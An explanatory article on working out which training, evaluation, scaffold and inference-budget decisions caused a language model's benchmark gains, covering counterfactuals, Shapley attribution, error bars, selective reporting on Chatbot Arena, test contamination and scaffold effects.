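# Working out which training decisions raised an AI model's benchmark scores when the lab discloses little

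## What it means to say that a training decision caused a gain

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, with a rule for marking the answers. AI companies publish benchmark scores with almost every new language model, and the new scores are usually higher than the old ones. Attribution means saying how much of a change in scores resulted from one decision, such as using a new mix of training text or a longer period of practice on programming problems. This is difficult because companies change many things between models and publish little about most of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, traces the main gaps in the evidence about AI development to this lack of public information.

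### How developers make and test a model

Labs develop a model in stages, and each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an unusually full account of this process. In it, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six models and releases their training data, code and saved intermediate versions.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute (the total amount of calculation). The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The result is the base model, from which a company may make several released models. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Decisions about the model's size, its internal design, and the amount and choice of text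 can all change a score. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) cites a comparison in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on three web collections with the same budget. The best collection beat the other two by 3 and 7 points on an average of ten benchmarks.

Mid-training continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller and more selective body of text. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards reasoning, code, long documents and records of models using tools. It also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once, in steps, from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The effect on a final score can be modest. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to a base model and to a mid-trained copy of it. The copy solved 63.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the original solved 61.2%. The copy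 still scored higher after a short run of reinforcement learning.

Post-training covers every later change to the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks itself, and rewards strengthen whatever led to success. Developers decide which tasks the model practises on, how to mark its attempts, how long to train it and in what order to carry out the steps. The K2 Team trained five RL specialists from one mid-trained model, in areas such as search, tool use and science. It then merged their weights and fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations.

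Most of those demonstrations came from other developers' models, chiefly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. This is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It makes credit harder to assign because some of the student model's gains come from decisions another lab made about the teacher model.

Decisions about how to test a model can also change its score without changing its weights. One is the inference budget, which limits the tokens, attempts, time or money the model may use on each test item. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a live computer terminal, the K2 Team lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 53.2% with medium effort and 80.9% with maximum effort.

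The other is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions, memory and retries. It can be hard to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The 375-billion-parameter model scored 37.8% on Terminal-Bench after mid-training, 46.1% after RL and merging, and 70.2% at release. The last gain, of 24 points, came with fine-tuning on sessions recorded in the same scaffold that the test used. That scaffold rejects any reply in the wrong format, and rejections fell from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11. The model also learned to wait when the terminal stalled, instead of getting stuck in long runs of interrupt commands, which had happened in 11.6% of attempts. Some of the 24 points must come from familiarity with this scaffold, but the K2 Team's figures aren't enough to determine how many.

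### The score with the decision and the score without it

A claim that a decision caused a gain is a claim about a model that may never have existed, the one the company would have made otherwise. The definition is short:

effect of a decision = score with the decision − score without it, all else fixed.

The missing score is the counterfactual, and it must be defined carefully. "Without the new data" could mean replacing the new data with an equal amount of old data or training on less data overall, and these are different experiments. "All else fixed" also leaves a choice open, as an invented example will show.

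Suppose a company changes its training data and its RL method at the same time. There are four possible models:

| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 40 | 48 |
| New data | 50 | 70 |

The new recipe raises the score by 30 points, from 40 to 70. If the data changes first, the score goes from 40 to 50, so the new data adds 10 points and the new RL adds the other 20. If the RL changes first, the score goes from 40 to 48, so the new RL adds 8 points and the new data adds 22. Both figures for the data satisfy the definition. They differ because the first is measured with the old RL method and the second with the new one.

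Made alone, the two changes add 10 and 8 points, or 18 together. Made jointly they add 30. The remaining 12 points are the interaction, the part of a gain that appears only when the company makes both changes:

70 − 50 − 48 + 40 = 12.

The four scores don't determine how to divide those 12 points between the two changes. A common convention is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide what a group earns jointly. It averages what each change adds over every order in which the changes could have been made. The data gets (10 + 22) / 2 = 16 points and the RL gets (8 + 20) / 2 = 14. The shares add up to the full 30, and with only two changes the method splits the interaction in half.

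The average is a rule for sharing credit. It can mislead as a forecast because no experiment in the example would change the score by 16 points. Dropping the new data from the company's finished recipe would lower its score by 22 points, while adding that data would raise the score of a rival still using the old RL by 10.

An outsider knows only the two published scores, 40 and 70. Those scores are equally consistent with a different case, in which the model would have scored 68 with only the new data and 42 with only the new RL. The data would then have added 28 points and the RL 2, with no interaction between them. The outsider can't tell from the published scores which case is true.

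Even the company seldom has the full table of results. Five changed decisions give 32 possible recipes and 120 orders in which to make the changes. Allen-Zhu estimates that one 8-billion-parameter pretraining run costs roughly $100,000, so training all 32 recipes at that small size would cost about $3.2 million. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Interactions in real training

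The 12 points in the example are made up, but interactions at least as strong do occur. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each training stage contained. They varied how often pretraining included simple problems from one setting, then applied the same RL to every model. With no exposure to the setting, or 0.1%, RL did not extend the model's skills to that setting. With 1% exposure, it did, even on the hardest problems. Nearly all of that gain is interaction, because neither the small amount of data nor the RL would have produced much of it alone.

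Larger models show something similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe strongly improved reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen models but not in Meta's Llama. The proposed explanation is that Qwen's mid-training, unlike Llama's, was rich in reasoning. If that is right, a claim such as "RL adds ten points" is incomplete without specifying the starting model.

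A score taken partway through training can therefore be misleading. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a model trained in the usual separate stages was more accurate before RL than any alternative, but the best alternatives overtook it after RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accordingly proposes choosing mid-training data for the skills that RL will need later, not just for the score before RL.

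Some developers publish a score after every training stage, which is far more than most outsiders get. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the average over 37 benchmarks was 47.3 after supervised fine-tuning, 49.3 after RL, 54.8 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 55.0 after a last stage that aligned the model with a written charter. The developers say the difference between consecutive scores "isolates what the intervening stage contributes", but it does so only for that stage at that point in the sequence. Preference training added 5.5 points to a model that had already been through RL, and might have added more or less without it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing five routes through post-training, including preference training before RL and RL before preference training.

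### Ablations, confounds and a common unit

Researchers can measure a missing score directly with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, found that reports on new models omit this test for most of their claimed novelties.

Allen-Zhu's experiments show how much a comparison can hold fixed. He tested whether a standard model improves with Canon layers, a small design change that adds connections between neighbouring tokens. Within each pair of runs, he kept the training tokens, their order, the random seed, the model size, the software and the evaluation the same. He measured the base models because post-training would have introduced further differences. The change raised the average score across 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

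That is small compared with the effects of possible confounds. A confound is something that changed together with the suspected cause and could explain the result instead. In Nvidia's comparison, the choice of web collection made a difference of up to 7 points. Tuning also matters. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, without the new layers, scored 2.5 points above Nvidia's equivalent, which had the same data and budget. If he had compared his new design with Nvidia's published score, he would have credited the design with points that came from careful tuning. Comparisons between finished models from different companies usually have several confounds like these.

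Points on different benchmarks are also hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller step than ten on a vocabulary quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. To calculate it, researchers take a model trained as efficiently as possible on compute C without the technique, measure the score that the technique gives at the same C, and estimate the compute C′ that would reach that score without the technique. The gain is C′ / C, so if a model without the technique would need five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5.

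One weakness of the unit is that its value depends on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues put one fine-tuning method, InstructGPT, at more than 3,900 for following instructions and at no gain on many other language tests. The value can also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The transformer's advantage was about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. Gains also don't simply multiply. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested implied a combined factor of 21.7 when measured one at a time, but gave 7.9 together. This combined gain was smaller than the separate results suggested, whereas in the invented example it was larger. Someone who combines published ablations to explain a new model can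 therefore overestimate or underestimate the total gain.

### Three questions that people mix up

The question of what caused a model's gain concerns one recipe and its near alternatives, but people often answer it with evidence about the whole field. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and used Shapley values to attribute 60–95% of the progress to greater scale and 5–40% to better algorithms. They warn that their method cannot give reliable figures for specific innovations, or separate better data from better use of data. Their percentages also cover only pretraining, while according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use. The study's percentages therefore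 shouldn't be applied to a newly released model.

Whether a decision would work if another lab copied it is a separate question, because the answer depends on what that lab already has. The rival, for example, would gain 10 points from data that gained its owner 22. Türkoğlu points to work by Narang and colleagues, who tried many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not help there. A successful model is therefore weak evidence for any particular change it contains. Someone who just wants to pick the better model needs only a fair comparison of the finished products.

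Forecasters want to know whether a gain came from something that can keep growing. If it came from ten times more compute, the next gain depends on chips and money, and if it came from new practice tasks, the next depends on finding more of them. Research managers need to know what caused a gain to decide where to spend. Regulators who set thresholds in training compute rely on compute to track ability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that better pretraining methods would continue to improve models even if compute stopped growing, though it also finds that the largest gains tend to come from methods that need a lot of compute. Davidson and colleagues report that many post-training techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

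The cause of a gain also bears on whether it reflects real ability. A higher score may come from broader skill, from practice with the test's format, or from choices that developers made while watching that benchmark. The Apertus developers set aside six benchmarks and never used them to choose between versions. The last stage of training on their smaller model raised the average on the benchmarks they did watch from 54.8 to 55.0, but the average on the six others fell from 52.6 to 51.7. Differences this small may be noise, but a reader who saw only the first pair of averages would have counted the stage as an improvement.

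## Checking that the two scores can be compared

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 73% on a benchmark where the old one scored 70%. Before looking for a cause in the training, an outsider should check that the gain is real. The two scores may come from different versions of the test or from different settings. The gap may be due to chance, or the company may have published the best of many results. The new model's training data may also have included the answers. The easiest checks come first, since they often require only the company's own documentation.

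### Version and grader

A benchmark can change while its name stays the same. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, rates each model by its "time horizon", which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its tasks, with new test software, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had rated. Most new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the other 19 models have estimates only from the old version. Composite indices change too. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced one coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with another, DeepSWE, in two of its indices. Scores on those indices from before the change can't be compared with scores from after it.

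Errors that affect every model alike do less harm, because a flawed measure can still show growth if it stays the same throughout. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in METR's estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

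The grader is the program or person that decides whether an answer is right. For SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, the grader is a program that runs tests on each proposed fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails.

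Graders also make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to 251 of the 500 tasks, and 2,184 of 11,041 fixes failed them. The five best agents lost 14.56 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Few announced gains are that large, so two scores can't be usefully compared if the grader changed between them.

### Prompt, settings and attempts

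*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a score varies when only the test procedure changes. The researchers ran nine small open models, of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems. One set was AIME'24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American school competition, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points.

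Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's answers, gave scores with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points over 20 runs. Changing the temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, changed accuracy by up to 15 points. The same model's scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Two standard testing programs both gave one model 26.6%, but they gave another 22.2% and 17.7%. Models trained to follow instructions also scored lower when the prompt lacked the chat format they were trained on, and all models scored lower when a limit on output length cut off their answers.

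A fair comparison may require different settings for each model, because a temperature that suits one may lower the other's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings such as temperature separately for each model, keeping each model's settings fixed across tasks, and running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds.

They then re-tested published claims under this procedure. The developers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning (RL) on a small distilled DeepSeek model. In the re-test, the three OpenRS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, and the model they started from scored 28.7%. Of the RL models built on that base, only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, improved robustly across the benchmarks. Gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions held up better. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5%, compared with 12.3% for its 7-billion-parameter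 starting model. The results show that a reported 10-point gain can disappear when someone else runs the test, but they are weak evidence of what RL does for a leading model now, because the models tested were small and date from early 2025.

The number of attempts needs its own check. Pass@1 is the share of items that a model solves in one try, and pass@4 is the share that it solves at least once in four. For an item with a chance p of success on each independent try,

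chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with an even chance of solving every item has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 94%, while a model that always solves half the items and never solves the others gets 50% on both, so you can't convert one figure into the other without results for each item. For DeepSWE, Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, charts pass@1 over four full runs and lists pass@4 in a separate column of the data. The scaffold and the number of tokens allowed per attempt can affect a score as much as the choice between pass@1 and pass@4.

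### Error bars

A score on 500 items is an estimate of how the model would do on all the similar items that the designers might have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. When each answer is simply right or wrong, a score p on n independent items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.02, or 2 points.

For two scores with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the announced 3-point gain, from a loss of about 2.7 points to a gain of about 8.7. Two equally good models would score 3 or more points apart about 30% of the time. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 bugs, from mid-training.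 If each score came from one run, readers can't distinguish that gain from noise without more detail.

That detail is each model's result on each item. The calculation above treats the two models as if they had answered different items. When they answer the same items, an easy or hard set moves both scores in the same direction, and this shared effect cancels in the difference. Only items on which the models' results differ add to the noise.

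Suppose the new model solves 20 items that the old one missed and fails 5 that the old one solved. The net gain is 15 items, or 3 points. The standard error of the difference is now

√((25/500 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 0.01, or 1 point,

and the interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.9 points, so the gain is probably real. But suppose instead that the new model solves 40 items the old one missed and fails 25 it had solved. The headline scores are the same 70% and 73%, yet the standard error is 1.6 points and the interval just includes zero.

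An outsider without item-level results can still ask how similar the models would have to be for the gain to count. Miller's formula for this uses the correlation between their item scores:

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

In the example, a 3-point difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level only if the correlation is above about 0.7. A correlation that high is plausible for two versions of one model but less so for models from different companies.

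Published error bars are often too narrow. Questions that share a passage aren't independent, because a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises 2026 work by Messing, who found that reported standard errors were 40 to 60% too small in typical testing pipelines.

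Repeating a test averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Miller shows that in an example where difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance. Ten runs on AIME'24 can establish that one model is better at those 30 problems, but not that it is better at mathematics in general.

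### Selective reporting

An error bar describes one measurement, so it doesn't account for the upward bias when a company makes several and publishes the highest. If a company tests ten equally good variants of a model, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3 points, too high. That would produce the whole announced gain even if the model had not improved.

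On a fixed benchmark the inflation is usually smaller than this, because all ten variants face the same items and share part of their luck. Measuring the winner again on new items corrects for the inflation, because luck on the earlier items doesn't carry over. Choosing among benchmarks can also inflate the apparent gain. If a new model is no better than the old one on any of 20 independent benchmarks, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one shows a gain beyond the 95% bar.

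The best-documented dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies privately tested many unnamed variants and released only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard before its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

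As an experiment, they also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the advantage of picking the best variant, but the paper's figures conflict. It gives the advantage as about 100 rating points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

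LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gains depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also noted that the ratings of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, and that any provider may test variants.

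LMArena is right that the margins overlap, but when they do, picking the highest score can mean picking the luckiest one. With margins of about 20 points either side, the better of two identical copies would look about 6 points too good on average, and the best of 27 would look about 20 points too good. Fresh votes on the released model remove this bias, so a reader needs to know whether the rating rests on votes cast before or after the choice. In 2025, LMArena adopted a rule that if a provider tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the score is marked "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes come in. The developer and blogger Simon Willison objected that the operators' first reply avoided the main problem, since hidden scores let companies pick winners and deprive the public of information about the rest.

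Selection can also lead people to attribute a score to the wrong model. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised to please human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the publicly downloadable version. Anyone who used Llama 4's published training to explain the original rating would have been explaining a different model's score.

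### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies, were in the training data. It distorts a comparison only to the extent that it differs between the two models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found a correlation of 0.997 between the rankings of 47 public models on original and reworded test items. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and more recent evidence shows large differences between models.

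Labs rarely release their training data, so outsiders look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour, for example by testing it on items written after its training. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models on both the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. LIMR, an RL-trained version of a Qwen mathematics model, scored 10.0 points higher than its base model on the 2024 problems but 0.9 points lower on the 2025 problems. This fits memorisation or overfitting, but the 2025 problems were also harder, which alone can shrink a gain. Testing on new items also can't rule out subtler preparation. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes cases where the items are new but their pattern is so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.

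Researchers can also rewrite old items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 89 DeepSWE coding tasks with versions that had slightly altered requirements or starting code.

| | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original tasks | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Score on the altered tasks | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop in points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

Some of each drop may reflect harder tasks. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, lowered even uncontaminated models' scores by about 21 points, so they subtract a clean model's drop before drawing conclusions. The comparison between the two coding models is more reliable than either drop alone. Kimi's lead shrinks from 8.0 points to 5.5, but with only 89 tasks, that 2.5-point change could be noise. Rewriting can also miss contamination. Xiao and Cheng's test detected none of the models that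 other researchers had deliberately trained on the reworded items, though newly written items of the same kind did expose them.

Another test is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model that does better on the earlier items may be remembering them. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models answering forecasting questions were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate when the outcome was known before their cutoff. The models' ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with their ranking on the 94 clean ones. But older items may just be easier. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover research findings, found no consistent advantage for older tasks after controlling for difficulty, though with wide error bars. Xiao and Cheng tried sorting models by release date and found that 9 of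 11 benchmarks had no model old enough for a clean comparison.

Models that recite the test give more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four public base models keep writing after they had answered a question, and counted the other test items they reproduced in full, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error from the original, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When every leaked item was marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four to last. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

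The adjusted score is too harsh in that a model could solve some leaked items without having seen them, and too lenient in that only exact copies count as leaks. Recitation tests work best on open base models. To test closed models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash at length, and all three reproduced details of SWE-bench Verified fixes. That proves the models had been exposed to some items, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

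Exposure to test material can also change between versions of a model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked whether models stated rules that appear only in the hidden grading tests for 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 tasks and the earlier Kimi K3 on 1. Any gain by the newer model on that benchmark is therefore suspect. A training decision may still have caused the gain, but it could have been a choice of data that included test material, deliberately or by accident.

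### Checklist

| Check | Verdict if it fails |
|---|---|
| Did both models face the same items, version and grader? | No gain established. Find scores from one version. |
| Did both have a suitable prompt and comparable settings? | The test procedure may explain the gap. Credit nothing to training until someone re-tests both. |
| Do both scores use the same number of attempts? | Discard the comparison. |
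| Does the interval for the difference exclude zero, using item-level results if possible? | Call the gain unproven, which is weaker than calling it absent. |
| Is the tested model the released one, and does its score come from after the choice of variant? | Treat the gain as an upper limit, or wait for a fresh measurement. |
| Does the gain survive on fresh or rewritten items? | Describe it as a gain on this benchmark only, and list test exposure among the possible causes. |

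## Separating the model from its scaffold and inference budget

A real gain in score may not come from training at all. An agent's score depends on the model, its scaffold (many papers call it a "harness") and its inference budget, and companies often change all three at once. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games tripled after OpenAI changed two settings in the scaffold. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other condensed long conversations. The model did not change, so no training decision explains any of the gain.

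Evaluators can separate a model's effect on the score from the effects of its scaffold and inference budget by running the old and new models in the same scaffold, running one model in several scaffolds, or plotting score against inference budget. Outsiders who can't run the models can look for published tests that do this.

### Both models in the same scaffold

Testing models in the same scaffold prevents one company's engineering from counting as its model's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold. Changing the scaffold can shift a single model's score by much more. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public collection of agent tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for programming and 34%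 in a general-purpose one.

The computers used to run the benchmark also need to match. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources, keeping the model and scaffold the same. Success rates rose as the limits loosened, mainly because there were fewer infrastructure errors.

Even a well-matched comparison gives the gain for one scaffold only. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks such as researching a question on the web. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Planner-actor-rater divides the work into planning, acting and reviewing. Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan before it starts. For four of the models, accuracy on the 86 harder questions was:

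| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Suppose Sonnet were a company's old model and Opus its new one. Switching to Opus would add 3.5 points in ReAct, 9.3 in planner-actor-rater and 11.4 in planner-then-executor. If the company tested Sonnet in ReAct and Opus in planner-actor-rater, it could announce a gain of 31.4 points. Under the Shapley method, 6.4 of those points would come from the model and 25.0 from the scaffold.

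The ranking changes too, with a different model in first place in each column. The evidence for these reversals is weaker than it appears, because the confidence intervals of the top two models overlap in every scaffold. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so its column mixes the effect of the tools with that of the loop. And the table leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting only Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as wrong, Opus falls to 69.8% and 65.5% in the last two columns. GPT-5.5 then leads in the first two scaffolds, but Gemini still overtakes it in the third.

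The cleanest comparison is between the last two scaffolds, which had identical tools. Gemini scored 10.9 points higher with planner-then-executor (95% interval 3.5 to 18.6), while Opus's score barely changed.

### One model in several scaffolds

Running one model in several scaffolds measures how much a change of scaffold alone could have added to its score. Published estimates differ widely. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scores, among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds. The median gap between the best and worst models in the same scaffold was 12.0 points. Repeat entries of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

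Controlled tests of popular scaffolds have found much smaller differences. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs without changing anything. Where they could set an upper limit on the difference between two scaffolds, that limit was 2 to 5 points. Swapping scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found no significant advantage for the companies' own products over METR's plainer scaffolds. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples.

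Most of this disagreement probably comes from which scaffolds were compared. A leaderboard collects entries from many teams and dates, so one weak entry can widen the gap between best and worst. Liu and Han compared three mature products. Switching from a weak or unsuitable scaffold could therefore explain a 15-point gain, but switching between two good ones usually couldn't.

A scaffold's effect can reverse with a different model, though. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another. The type of task can also reverse the effect. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found that Anthropic's own scaffold put Opus 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks in code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest tasks. Scaffolds also matter more when the model's context is limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested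 a model limited to 20,480 tokens of context. A version of the scaffold that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

Equal scores don't prove that two scaffolds are interchangeable. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of those differences may be due to chance, given how much Liu and Han's results varied between identical runs.

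Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how well agent tests rank the underlying models. Their measure runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = M / (M + I/t + S/s + R/(t × s)).

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. I reflects how far particular tasks favour particular models, S reflects how far particular scaffolds favour particular models, and R is the remaining noise. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but leaves S/s unchanged, so a test with many tasks but only one scaffold can still give an unreliable ranking of models.

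On nine HAL benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

### What scaffolds are worth

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of scaffold effects using HAL data on 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. HAL typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one made for the particular benchmark, and records accuracy and cost. The researchers plotted accuracy against cost for each scaffold, then traced how each model's accuracy and cost changed between scaffolds. Claude Opus analyzed the data under their guidance.

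Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so by using many more tokens. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers compare this with two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, switching to the specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the switch helped some models and hurt others, and two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their relative order.

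They also used regression to test whether models or scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy. Cost and the choice of benchmark together explained about 52% of it. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model. This result depends on which scaffolds and models were in the sample, so it is weak evidence about any particular gain. Including one very poor scaffold would make scaffolds look more important, even with the same models. Controlling for cost probably also removes part of the difference between models, since stronger models tend to cost more.

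The data didn't allow separate estimates of the effects of a scaffold's parts, such as its tools, memory and instructions. Most scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so a specialised scaffold may score well because it is overfitted to that benchmark. There was also too little data over time to estimate how fast scaffolds are improving.

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an agent scaffold called LATS improved HumanEval results as much as a more than 10-fold increase in training compute would, at about 80 times the running cost. They estimated that asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9-fold on many benchmarks, at about 10 times the running cost. They based these estimates on other researchers' results and ran no experiments of their own. Comparing their 10 with the later 100 doesn't show how much scaffolds have improved, because the first is a multiple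 of training compute and the second is a saving in running cost.

### Score against tokens or cost

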